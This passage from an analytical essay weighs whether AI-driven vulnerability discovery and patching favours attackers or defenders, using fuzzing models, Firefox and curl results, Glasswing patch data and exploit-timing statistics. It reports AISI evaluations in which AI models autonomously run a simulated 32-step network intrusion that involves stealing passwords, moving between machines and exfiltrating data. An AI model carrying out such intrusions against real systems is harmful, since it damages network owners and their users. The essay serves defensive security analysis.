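The attacker's search can be treated as a continuation of the defender's, because the flaws that count are those a single search of D + A inputs would first find in its last A inputs. If each doubling of inputs adds the same number of flaws, c, the formula becomes c × log₂(1 + A/D). Finding five more flaws with a hundredfold increase in inputs implies a c of about 0.75. The next table uses this value as an illustration and is not a result from the paper.

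| Attacker's effort compared with defender's | Flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses |
|---|---|
| One-tenth | 0.1 |
| Equal | 0.75 |
| Double | 1.2 |
| Ten times | 2.6 |
| A hundred times | 5.0 |

(Böhme and Falk put the chance that an attacker with double the machines finds a flaw at 15% or less, which looks too low. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling is 15% of the way to a hundredfold increase, but in their example the whole distance is worth five flaws, not one.)

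The table is the same whether the defender has a thousand machines or a million, because only the ratio of the two efforts matters as long as each doubling of effort brings the same number of new flaws. At equal effort, the attacker can expect exactly as many flaws as the next doubling would bring. The balance shifts toward offense while that number grows and toward defense once it shrinks. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, it shrinks to zero. In Böhme and Falk's data, it mostly held steady, though they could test only a limited range.

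An attacker with a different tool would do better than the table implies. The formula assumes that both sides run the same fuzzer, which can't find some kinds of flaw at any budget.

### Tokens or ability

A week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Breunig argued that security is a spending race. AISI had just reported that the model's results on a simulated attack kept improving as its token budget grew, up to the test's limit of 100 million tokens. Breunig reasoned that if an AI model keeps finding exploits for as long as someone pays, a defender has to spend more tokens looking for them than attackers will. He compared this to the "proof of work" behind cryptocurrencies, in which computers compete to solve puzzles by brute force and more computing wins more often. Falling token prices wouldn't help the defender, because both sides would buy more tokens, and the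 market value of an exploit would still set the defender's bill.

The fuzzing formula supports part of this. If c is 0.75 and D is now the defender's spending in dollars, an attacker who spends little compared with the defender pays about 0.92 × D for each flaw it can expect to find. Searching is profitable only if a flaw is worth more than that. A defender who faces attackers willing to pay $1 million for a flaw should therefore spend about $1.1 million on searching, and can leave many flaws unfound. Larger programs usually have more flaws to find at each doubling of spending, so their defenders must spend more. If c is 10, the same defender would need to spend about $14 million. These illustrative figures assume that both sides pay the same prices and use the same tools, and that each flaw has one buyer.

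So a defender only needs to make the next flaw cost attackers more than it is worth, even if some flaws remain. According to *The zero-days are numbered*, by Firefox maker Mozilla, this was already the industry's aim before AI. Mozilla's security team thought eliminating exploits was unrealistic, so it tried to make them so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them.

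Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and blogs as antirez, disputed the comparison between finding vulnerabilities and proof of work. A computer that keeps guessing at a cryptocurrency puzzle will eventually solve it, but a model that keeps reading the same code won't necessarily find the flaw. Repeated runs take different paths through the code, but once they have tried every path that this model would think of, the limit is the model's ability.

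Sanfilippo's example is a flaw in how OpenBSD handles network connections. The code fails to check the start of a range of data, a number can overflow, and the program can reach a branch that its authors thought impossible. Each problem matters little until someone sees how they combine. Sanfilippo reports that weak models sometimes flag the first two because they resemble common bugs, but can't explain how they cause a problem. Somewhat stronger models make fewer false claims, so they are less likely to flag anything, and only a model as strong as Mythos Preview finds the real flaw. He concludes that better models, and earlier access to them, will decide who wins.

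Sanfilippo tried this on one flaw and doesn't say how many attempts he made, so his example shows how a ceiling could arise but not where it usually lies. If he is right, each model can find only a limited set of flaws. A defender who found and fixed all of them could be fully protected against attackers using the same model, but would gain little protection against attackers using a better one.

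AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives some support to both views. AISI and the security company Irregular gave old and new models much larger budgets than testers usually allow, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. When AISI raised its limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens, models solved about 8% of its tasks for the first time. Older models gained less, which fits the idea of a ceiling, but the newest models hadn't clearly reached one.

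AISI also found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. This is a steep form of diminishing returns, since the millionth extra token adds much less than the first, although Breunig wrote that the models showed no sign of diminishing returns. The cost per success fell at first, then rose because the extra tokens increasingly went to attempts that had already gone wrong or to problems the model couldn't solve at any budget. AISI warns that it ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, and that results from the research organization METR suggest the pattern may not hold for all software tasks.

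### What a simulated attack can show

The test that prompted Breunig's article is The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI also used to compare open-weight and closed models. The model has to explore the network, steal passwords, move between machines, work out how unfamiliar programs function and, at the end, steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps fall into nine milestones and that long runs rely on compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a run so the model can continue.

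According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Both had up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI expected further gains with more tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

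These results show that testers who cap the token budget can badly underestimate what an attacker can do, but they don't test whether vulnerabilities run out.

The designers built the network with a route through it, and each run starts with the same weaknesses in place, however many times earlier runs have used them. N in the zero-day formula therefore doesn't shrink. The score measures how far a model gets along this known path, so an improvement from step 16 to step 22 doesn't show how many other paths exist. The curve will level off when the model reaches step 32, but only because the test has no more steps.

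The test also has no defender. AISI points out that no one monitors the network, it has no defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network. The results therefore describe the attacker's success when D is zero, so they can't test Breunig's rule about how much the defender must spend to match the attacker.

A test on Zero Energy, a later AISI network without a planted route, comes closer to a search for unknown flaws, but again nobody repaired the network between attempts.

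#### What one attempt costs

Breunig gives the cost of an attempt as $12,500, or $125,000 for all ten, which works out to $125 per million tokens. Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, cites a much lower figure from AISI's own paper on the test, in which the best Opus 4.6 run used 100 million tokens and cost about $80, or $0.80 per million. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, so an attempt with the same mix of tokens would cost about $400.

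The gap probably comes from how an AI agent uses tokens. At each step it rereads much of what it has already read and written, so most of the 100 million tokens are input. AI companies usually charge much less for input than for text the model writes, and even less for input the model has recently processed. Breunig's figure would be right only if the company charged its highest rate for every token.

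Bowley estimates $880 for Mythos Preview because he assumes the later steps use more tokens. But AISI capped Mythos Preview at 100 million tokens too, so $400 is probably closer. The table shows the average cost of one completed attack, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate.

| Estimate | One attempt | Completed attack, 3 successes in 10 | Completed attack, 6 successes in 10 |
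|---|---|---|---|
| Breunig | $12,500 | $41,700 | $20,800 |
| Bowley | $880 | $2,900 | $1,500 |
| Opus 4.6 cost times five | $400 | $1,300 | $670 |

Bowley concluded that a human expert would be cheaper and more reliable, at $1,750 to $2,625 for 14 hours of work. AISI's article gives 20 hours, which would raise the human cost to $2,500 to $3,800. The later version of Mythos Preview is cheaper than the human by either estimate.

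Attackers and defenders both pay the lower price, so a spending race is still possible, but more organizations can afford to take part. A small software company that couldn't spend $125,000 on ten searches of its product could probably spend $4,000.

### Firefox and curl

Searches of real software are better evidence about the supply. In early 2026 Mozilla used Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in Firefox, which led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. It then tried an early version of Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found. Mozilla writes that in 2025 a single such bug in a well-protected program would have caused an emergency.

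Mozilla optimistically concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders are reaching the point where they can find them all. It argues that the model seems able to find every kind of flaw that human experts find. Before, attackers could spend months of expert effort on one flaw that automated tools had missed, while defenders couldn't put that much effort into every part of the program. This advantage shrinks if all flaws take little effort to find. Mozilla also hasn't seen any flaw that a top human researcher couldn't have found. It doesn't expect stronger models to reveal strange new kinds, because programmers built Firefox in modules that people can understand.

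The 271 fixes fit the opposite view at least as well. A search with Opus 4.6 had left hundreds of flaws behind, and Mozilla's evidence that Mythos Preview won't do the same is that the flaws it found look familiar. But a model can miss a familiar kind of flaw because the code is long or the steps are far apart, as in the OpenBSD case. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* agrees that the number of flaws is finite but argues that software is nowhere near saturation, since each stronger model reveals flaws that the last one couldn't find. AISLE, which sells security services and benefits if discovery stays difficult, also points out that a decade of continuous automated testing hasn't found all of OpenSSL's flaws and that brokers now pay more for exploits. But higher prices may also mean that exploits have become harder for attackers to get.

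A program with a fixed number of lines has a limited number of places to go wrong, but finding them all could cost far more than anyone can spend. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) considers the more pessimistic possibility that vulnerabilities are dense in the mathematical sense, and what this would mean for the cost of finding them. Fractions are dense because there is always another one between any two, so removing a few never leaves a gap.

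The count rose from 22 to 271 with the second model, but part of the increase may have come from a more thorough search. R&D World reports that by May, Mozilla regarded the system that directs the model and checks its findings as a more lasting asset than the model. Without the token budget for each search, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the model.

Results were very different for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet. R&D World reports that Mythos Preview found one confirmed low-severity flaw in curl's 178,000 lines of code. Earlier AI tools had found more. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, called the model's launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt".

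Firefox is a far larger program than curl, which explains some of the difference. At one flaw per 178,000 lines, 271 flaws would require about 48 million lines. Curl is also simpler to check, and earlier tools had already led to repairs. Defenders may have nearly cleared curl of the flaws that current tools can find, which would put it on the right-hand side of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, while Firefox may still have been near the peak.

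But a low count can also come from a poor search. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. According to R&D World, it found that a model just told to look for flaws covers a fraction of a percent of a 100,000-line program in one session. Cloudflare instead ran about fifty agents in parallel, each looking for one kind of attack in one area, and had another model try to disprove their findings. A report that a model found only one flaw is therefore weak evidence about the supply unless we also know how much of the code the model examined.

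Cloudflare's system also has a stage that removes duplicates, so its agents must often find the same flaws. Torvalds's complaint about repeated reports to the Linux security list suggests that outside researchers with similar tools do too. Like high rediscovery rates, these duplicates don't prove that the supply is running out. In Sanfilippo's terms, the searchers may have exhausted what the model can find while other flaws remain in the program.

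### New code keeps adding flaws

Even a complete search can find flaws only in the code that exists that day. Suppose programmers add I new flaws to a program each month, and defenders remove a share r of all open flaws each month. The number of open flaws falls only while removals outnumber additions. It eventually settles at I/r, where the two are equal, and a flaw stays open for 1/r months on average. The values below are made up.

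| New flaws per month | Share removed each month | Open flaws in the long run | Average time a flaw stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 200 | 20 months |
| 10 | 20% | 50 | 5 months |
| 40 | 5% | 800 | 20 months |
| 40 | 20% | 200 | 5 months |

If AI quadruples both the removal rate and the number of new flaws, the stock of flaws ends up the same size, as in the model by Cosandal and colleagues, but each flaw stays open a quarter as long.

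The effect of a single cleanup fades. If defenders in the first row fix 150 of the 200 open flaws at once and then go back to removing 5% a month, the stock climbs back to about 120 within a year and 156 within two. Mozilla's 271 fixes will have a lasting effect only if Mozilla keeps searching about as intensively or writes new code with fewer flaws.

Defenders can also stop flaws before they enter the stock. Breunig expects programmers who use AI agents to add a third stage after development and review, in which agents look for exploits until the budget runs out. If this stage removes half of the new flaws before release, the long-run stock halves in every row of the table. Defenders have an advantage before release that they never have later, because attackers usually can't see the code, though many open-source projects are developed in public. Flaws are also cheap to find in new code,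 because nobody has removed the easy ones yet.

Fixes can also introduce new vulnerabilities. Rescorla assumed they never do, but Cloudflare's head of security warns that teams that release fixes faster than they can test them may create worse bugs than the ones they fix.

Mozilla acknowledges that if AI writes so much code that people no longer understand it, new flaws could also become more complex as quickly as models get better at finding them, or even faster. Its argument that the supply is finite depends on people being able to understand the code. If they can't, the number of open flaws might fall while the remaining ones become harder for everyone but the best-equipped attackers to find.

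### Measurements that would settle the question

The most useful measure is how many new flaws each doubling of search effort finds, since an attacker with equal effort can expect to find the same number. A software maker could measure this by freezing one version of a program and running the same model on it with 10 million tokens, then 20 million, 40 million and so on, recording each flaw's severity. Counts of 40, 38 and 41 new flaws at successive doublings would mean that equal increases in effort by both sides still barely change how many new flaws the attacker can expect to find. Counts of 40, 15 and 3 would mean that the supply of flaws this model can find is running out.

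Repeating the search on the same frozen version with each new model would show whether the model or the program limits the number of flaws found. If each new model finds hundreds more flaws, Sanfilippo and AISLE are right about where the limit lies. If each finds fewer new flaws than the last, Mozilla's optimism looks better founded. The version has to stay frozen because new code would add flaws and hide the decline.

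The overlap between two independent searches gives an estimate of how many flaws a program has. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and checking how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws and another, working independently with a different model, finds 80. If 40 are the same, the program has about 100 × 80 / 40 = 200 flaws, and the teams have missed about 60. If only 4 are the same, it has about 2,000. Two teams using the same model would produce an estimate that is too low, so each team should report which model it used.

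Finding when each flaw entered the code, as Rescorla did, would show whether defenders are clearing the backlog or only keeping up with new code. If most of the flaws found in a repeated search entered the code after the previous search, the program is running out of old flaws. Rescorla lacked a measure of search effort, which is now easier to get because a token budget records effort in a way that hours of human attention never did.

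None of this shows how attackers would fare, which requires testing both sides against each other. One AI agent could use a token budget to find and fix flaws in a copy of a real program, and a second agent could then use its own budget to try to break in. Raising both budgets together from 1 million to 10 million to 100 million tokens would test the rival claims. If Breunig is right, the attacker's success should stay about level, because it depends mainly on the ratio of the two budgets. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts that it would rise and then fall. If Sanfilippo is right, an attacker using the same AI model as the defender should eventually fail, but one using a better model should still get in.

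The hardest quantity to measure is the share of flaws known to real attackers that defenders have also found. The flaws attackers use come to light only when someone catches the attackers, so the sample leans toward careless ones. Software makers could still check whether their own earlier searches had found each flaw that turns up in a real attack. If a model had already reported most of these flaws, then defenders are searching in the right places, and the remaining problem is installing the fixes in time.

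## Do fixes reach users before exploits do?

Finding a flaw protects nobody by itself. Attackers can use it until the repaired version is running on the machine they want to break into, and that takes five more steps:

- Confirm: someone reproduces the flaw, checks that it is real and judges how serious it is.
- Repair: a programmer writes a fix.
- Test: the programmer checks that the fix works and breaks nothing else.
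- Release: the software's maker publishes the new version.
- Install: each user or company puts the new version on its own machines.

AI helps most with the early steps of fixing a vulnerability. A report that includes a working exploit is quick to confirm. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation as saying such a report is "basically job done for an engineer". Anthropic says many partners in Project Glasswing use the Mythos model to write patches. Testing is harder to hand over to AI, because a fix can pass every automatic test and still break something that one customer relies on. TNW (2026) reports that a scanning service Anthropic announced in August 2026 requires a person to approve every patch. AI has changed installation least, because its timing depends on when the owner is willing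 to interrupt a working system.

Releasing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see roughly where the flaw was. AI makes the comparison faster, as Ament and colleagues showed when GLM-5.3 reconstructed Firefox flaws from their fixes.

Even a well-handled disclosure can leave a long tail of vulnerable machines. In November 2021 a researcher privately told the Apache project about Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a very common piece of software. Apache had a patch ready when it announced the flaw 15 days later, and security teams worked around the clock to install it. Four months on, the internet was still "littered with vulnerable systems", in the words of Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*

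### Three models from 2022

Lohn and Jackson built simple models of three parts of hacking and changed the inputs to see how better AI might affect them. They warn that the inputs are too uncertain for precise answers, but hope the models will at least lead people to state their assumptions.

#### Phishing

In a phishing attack, a fake message tricks someone into letting the attacker in. The attacker in the model emails N people at one organization and needs one of them to click. But if anyone reports an email, or software flags one, the defenders use it to find all the others and the attack fails. If c is the chance that a recipient clicks and q is the chance that a given email raises no alarm, the attacker succeeds with probability:

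(1 − (1 − c)^N) × q^N

More emails make a click more likely and an alarm more likely too, so there is a best number to send.

| Emails | Click rate | Software flags an email | A person reports an email | Best number of emails | Undetected break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 3% | 1% | 1.5% | 26 | 28% |
| Written by AI | 30% | 1% | 1.5% | 9 | 84% |
| Written by AI, better detection | 30% | 25% | 0.5% | 2 | 28% |

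(The 84% doesn't follow from the inputs listed beside it. It matches a reporting rate of 0.5%, as in the last row. At 1.5%, the best campaign has eight emails and succeeds 77% of the time.)

Better-written emails triple the attacker's chance of success, but the attacker wants to send fewer of them, so being able to write millions doesn't help against a single organization. Lohn and Jackson conclude that organizations attackers already target may not see much change, while obscure ones may receive convincing emails for the first time.

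Detection had to become 25 times better to cancel a tenfold rise in clicks. This result also assumes that one alarm exposes the whole campaign. As with spam filters, that assumption may fail if AI makes every email different, including its links and sender. The attacker's best strategy would then be to send as many emails as possible, and a campaign of 26 would succeed more than 99% of the time even against the better detector.

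#### Vulnerability discovery

The second model assumes that searchers find new flaws at a rate proportional to t^(−α), where t is the time spent so far. A large α means the rate falls quickly. Lohn and Jackson take α from earlier research, using 3 for basic fuzzing and about 0.4 for groups of people who pool their findings.

The behavior changes at α = 1. Above it, the method can find only a limited number of flaws. With α = 3, a search that starts at t = 1 has made 99% of its discoveries by t = 10, so a faster computer finds the same flaws sooner, perhaps before the software's release. Below 1, the discoveries never run out. With α = 0.4, searching ten times as fast finds about four times as many flaws in the same period, and someone has to fix them all. (Böhme and Falk's fuzzers, which found the same number of flaws at each doubling of effort, correspond to α = 1 exactly.)

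Lohn and Jackson therefore favor tools that search faster over tools that search more creatively, which "may actually hurt more than they help". AI models now look more like the creative kind. Whether that hurts depends on what happens after a flaw is found. If the software's maker runs the search before release, finding more flaws only helps, but if the maker can't keep up with repairs, each discovery adds to a backlog of unfixed flaws that somebody else might find.

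#### Patching against exploitation

The third model combines three delays, based on studies from 2015 to 2017:

- About half of vulnerabilities had an exploit within 50 days.
- About 80% had a patch before their disclosure, and 80% of the rest got one within two months.
- After 100 days, only about half of machines had the patch for half of the vulnerabilities.

A machine is exposed if it lacks the patch and an exploit exists. The next table gives the estimated changes in exposure compared with exposure under those historical delays.

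| Change | Peak exposure | Exposure after 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Installation five times as fast | About 25% lower | "400 percent" lower |
| Patches written instantly | About 13% lower | About 20% lower |
| Exploits written instantly | Not given | 60% higher |
| Both written instantly | Not given | 30% higher |

Exposure can't fall by 400%, so Lohn and Jackson probably mean that it would be 400% higher, or five times as high, without the change. That would be an 80% cut.

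The last row matters most for scaling. If AI writes exploits and patches equally well, attackers gain. Most patches were ready by the day of disclosure, so writing them faster saves little time. Exploits often took weeks, and that delay protected people who were slow to install the patch.

A simplified, made-up example shows why installation matters more. Suppose the patch is ready on day 0, the share of machines without it halves every 100 days, and the chance that no exploit exists yet halves every 50 days.

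| Share of machines exposed | Day 10 | Day 30 | Day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow exploits, slow installation | 12% | 28% | 38% |
| Slow exploits, installation five times as fast | 9% | 12% | 2% |
| Instant exploits, slow installation | 93% | 81% | 50% |
| Instant exploits, installation five times as fast | 71% | 35% | 3% |

Faster installation nearly eliminates the long tail but helps much less in the first days. If exploits were instant, users would have to install patches about 30 times as fast as in the first row to bring day-10 exposure back to 12%.

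### A race between random times

The Lohn and Jackson model takes the attackers' effort as given. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, the attacker decides how hard to search after seeing the defender's preparations. It searches with effort a and finds a given flaw at rate r for each unit of effort. The defender finds and neutralizes the flaw at rate m. Each side's chance of success per hour stays the same however long it has been searching, so the attacker gets there first with probability:

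ra / (ra + m)

The race between exploits and fixes follows the ratio form, with speeds in place of budgets. If the attacker takes three weeks on average and the defender takes one, the attacker wins 25% of the time. If AI makes both twice as fast, the attacker still wins 25% of the time.

The harm from a break-in does change. The defender ends the break-in at rate μ, so it lasts 1/μ on average. If μ is one per week and each flaw has a 25% chance of leading to a break-in, the expected harm per flaw is a quarter of a week of access. Doubling μ halves that.

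#### When attacking isn't worth it

Let v be what access is worth to the attacker per week and c the cost of a unit of effort. A small effort a wins with probability of about ra/m, and the prize is then worth v/μ. Searching therefore pays only if v × r / (m × μ) is greater than c. The defender deters the attack altogether when:

m × μ ≥ v × r / c

Fast discovery and fast repair can substitute for each other here, because quick repair makes winning the race less valuable. In the paper's baseline example, the right-hand side is 4. The table applies the formulas to different defenses.

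| Defender's discovery rate (m) | Repair rate (μ) | Chance of a break-in | Expected time with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 29% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 2 | 29% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 0 |

Doubling either rate reduces break-ins equally, but doubling the repair rate also shortens the ones that happen.

The formula has an implication for scaling that the paper doesn't discuss. If AI doubles r and m but leaves μ alone, both sides of the inequality double and the chance of a break-in stays at 50%. If it doubles μ as well, the chance falls to 29%, and if all three rates quadruple, the attacker gives up. Equal progress therefore favors the defender only if repair speeds up too. That gain disappears if a unit of the attacker's effort gets cheaper by the same factor as it gets more productive.

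Deterrence may also cost more than it is worth. In one of the paper's examples, the defender does best by investing a little in both discovery and repair and accepting a one-in-three chance of a break-in. When attacks are very cheap, with c at an eighth of its baseline value, the best plan puts all the extra money into repair. The attacker's expected time with access is then 0.30, compared with 0.79 when the defender can invest only in discovery, and total cost falls from 6.57 to 4.10.

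The numbers are illustrative, and the paper is mainly about tricking AI systems into misbehaving. For ordinary software, two assumptions matter a lot. The first is that m includes every step up to neutralizing the flaw. If a company needs 2 days to find a flaw and 58 to confirm, fix and install, doubling its search speed cuts the total only from 60 days to 59. An attacker who only has to find and exploit the flaw gains much more from the same tool. The second is that harm grows with time, but a thief who copies a customer database in the first hour loses nothing when the company repairs the system a week later.

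### Automatic repair in a contest

The best controlled test of automatic repair is the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that had to find and fix flaws in open-source programs without human help. According to DARPA, the systems together found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11 of them.

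The systems fixed about four in five of the planted flaws they found. They used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are probably better. But a patch counted if it stopped the flaw and passed the contest's tests, even though no maintainer had agreed to look after the new code for years and no user had installed it. The contest is strong evidence that AI can write patches cheaply, but Lohn and Jackson estimate that speeding up this step helps defenders less than speeding up any other.

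### What happened to Glasswing's findings

Project Glasswing shows what happens outside a contest. Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software. The May figures in the next table come from Anthropic's first update and from dashboard text preserved by Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists. The November figures come from the current dashboard, Anthropic (2026).

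| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without that review. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports.

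Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic's total grew by about 149 reports a week and the number of patches by about 23. In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low because most reports were recent, it was probably missing some fixes, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. The first reason is weaker now, because Anthropic's usual disclosure deadline is 90 days. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May, about 60% of the flaws reported by then would still be open, though some of the early reports may have been duplicates.

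Anthropic also wrote in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported had patches by then, so the average presumably includes only those and leaves out the flaws that take longest to patch.

#### Disputes over the counts

Fewer findings need a repair than the 94% confirmation rate suggests. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer won't fix, for instance because attackers can't normally reach that part of the code.

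VulnCheck, a security company that sells vulnerability data, is much more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, only 15 more than in September. It is unclear why the dashboard shows 629. By either count, fixes lag far behind reports.

The ledger's duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months, but Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of its own findings. The rise therefore doesn't support VulnCheck's interpretation that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Anthropic withdraws findings that match a known issue, and withdrawals rose only from 245 to 419.

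Human checking has been a bottleneck throughout. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. OSS Scanner, the new opt-in service, sends projects reports that no person has reviewed, which moves the checking from Anthropic to the maintainers. Anthropic intends the service for teams that already keep up with their serious reports.

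How much work that means depends on the quality of the reports. According to Help Net Security, professional testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version and judged 85 worth disclosing, 11 real but duplicates, and one invalid. By contrast, VulnCheck reports that curl's maintainers decided 19 of 34 reports weren't vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had nine still to assess. Both samples are small, and curl has been searched for bugs unusually thoroughly. The two groups also judged different things, since a tester asks whether a bug is real, while a maintainer asks whether it endangers anyone who uses the program as intended.

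#### Owners who fix their own code

Companies seem to patch vulnerabilities faster when they control the code. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic product for businesses used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over twenty times the number of open-source patches from Glasswing by that date. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to these companies repairing their own software, while open-source fixes usually go through volunteers. The comparison is rough because the customer figure includes flaws of every kind.

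Glasswing's partners also work on their own code. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that they found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, compared with 5,500 from Anthropic's open-source scans between April and October. The partners' total comes from a survey of a limited number of them and doesn't show how many vulnerabilities they fixed. The open-source figures may therefore make software as a whole look worse than it is, but nobody outside those companies can check.

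Attackers seem to have used few of the flaws so far. VulnCheck has traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic's work and knows of attacks using two. One, in the publishing software Ghost, let a stranger read a site's database. VulnCheck considers the low number evidence against the alarm that accompanied Mythos Preview's launch. It could also mean that disclosing flaws privately works, or that attacks on the others haven't come to light. The count excludes the much larger number of flaws that Anthropic has found but not yet published.

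### How fast exploits arrive

Security companies often report that the time to exploit has fallen from months to days or hours. The direction may well be right, but the best-known series, from Google's Mandiant, is too sensitive to outliers to be a good basis for forecasts. Its average fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to 32 in 2021–2022 and five in 2023, but the 2023 average left out 15 vulnerabilities as outliers. With them, it would have been 47 days.

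Average times from disclosure to exploit cover only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, so they don't show how likely an attack is on a typical flaw. They also make exploits in recent years look faster than they are, because the slow ones haven't happened yet. Suppose attackers exploit three flaws 5, 40 and 400 days after disclosure. The average is about 148 days, but someone who calculates it after two months sees only the first two exploits and gets 22.5 days. It would be fairer to compare the share of each year's disclosed flaws that attackers had exploited within, say, 30 days.

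Attackers use zero-days before a patch exists, so counting them can push the average time to exploit to zero or below. A rise in zero-day attacks would then look like faster attacks on published flaws. The two problems need different remedies, because installing patches faster doesn't stop attacks that happen before the patch exists.

Claims that attackers exploit flaws within hours usually rest on single cases. When Anthropic tested Zhipu AI's model, building an exploit from already public flaws took eight hours. In the PaperCut campaign, one group attacking one product reached its first victim in under four hours. These cases show that a capable attacker can now do in a day what used to take weeks. They don't show that most flaws are exploited this quickly, and attackers still have to choose which ones are worth their time.

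Measurements of patching are somewhat more reliable, because companies can scan for missing updates. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches looked at known-exploited flaws in devices at the edge of company networks, such as firewalls. Organizations fully fixed only about 54% of them within the year, and the median time to fix them was 32 days. Even if Mandiant's five-day estimate of the time to exploitation is too low, attackers can beat a 32-day median without AI, so AI matters more in cases where defenders used to patch before attackers had an exploit.

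### Browsers and firewalls

Fixes used to reach users before exploits did, but mainly in software that updates itself. As an illustration, the next table compares a program whose unpatched copies halve every three days, roughly like a browser with automatic updates, with a device whose unpatched copies halve once a year.

| Exploit arrives after | Updated automatically, still unpatched | Rarely updated, still unpatched |
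|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.1% | 94% |
| 10 days | 10% | 98% |
| 1 day | 79% | 99.8% |

Faster exploits take away most of the protection that automatic updates gave, but they barely affect rarely updated devices, which were already exposed. A browser maker whose updates used to arrive well ahead of attackers now has to deliver them within hours, and it can't send an update to everyone at once because a faulty one could crash millions of machines.

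Cheap AI agents may remove whatever protection obscurity gave a device, and fixes take more steps to reach its owner. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website is a real bank. The library's developers have patched it, so it counts as fixed. But, as with Heartbleed, owners of devices that contain the library can't install the fix until the manufacturer releases its own update. Anthropic says that "patched" doesn't mean widely installed.

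For machines like these, defenses that don't depend on a patch matter more. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs that help a company notice an intruder. Some of these measures prevent break-ins, and others shorten them. In the Stackelberg model, shortening break-ins raises μ, which can deter an attacker even though the flaw is still there.

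### Signs that defenders are keeping pace

The numbers of flaws found and fixed don't tell us much about whether fixes reach users before exploits do, since both rise when people search harder. The backlog of reported but unpatched flaws is a better measure. If maintainers were keeping up with Glasswing, the backlog would stop growing, even with OSS Scanner sending more reports, but so far it has grown by roughly 126 a week.

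Measures of time to patch should include flaws that are still open, which an average over fixed flaws leaves out. Anthropic could publish the share of each month's reports that had a fix within 30, 90 and 180 days. If 20% of May's reports had a fix within 90 days and 50% of October's did, repair would be getting faster, regardless of the totals.

Neither figure covers installation. Measuring that would mean finding, for each serious flaw, the share of machines that still lacked the fix on the day a working exploit appeared. Software makers with automatic updates already have the installation data, and security companies that watch for attacks have much of the data on when exploits appear. Defenders are keeping pace if that share holds steady or falls while exploits arrive sooner. The share should be measured separately for browsers, company servers and devices such as firewalls, because a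 good result for browsers could hide a very bad one for firewalls.

The most direct evidence is how often attackers break in through flaws that already had a fix. If these break-ins become a smaller share of the total, and the total doesn't rise, users are catching up on installing fixes. If attackers can still get in through flaws whose fixes are months old, finding flaws faster won't help much.

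## Do large missile and drone attacks favor the attacker?

Unlike a software fix, an air defense unit uses up ammunition each time it stops an attack, so it needs more as attacks grow. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's salvo model, multiplying both missiles and interceptors by ten also multiplies hits by ten. Hits should grow faster than the attack if the supply of interceptors grows more slowly than the number of missiles, and more slowly than the attack if the supply grows faster.

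Russia's air campaign against Ukraine is the best test so far, because both sides have expanded greatly and weapon counts exist for almost every day.

### The record over Ukraine

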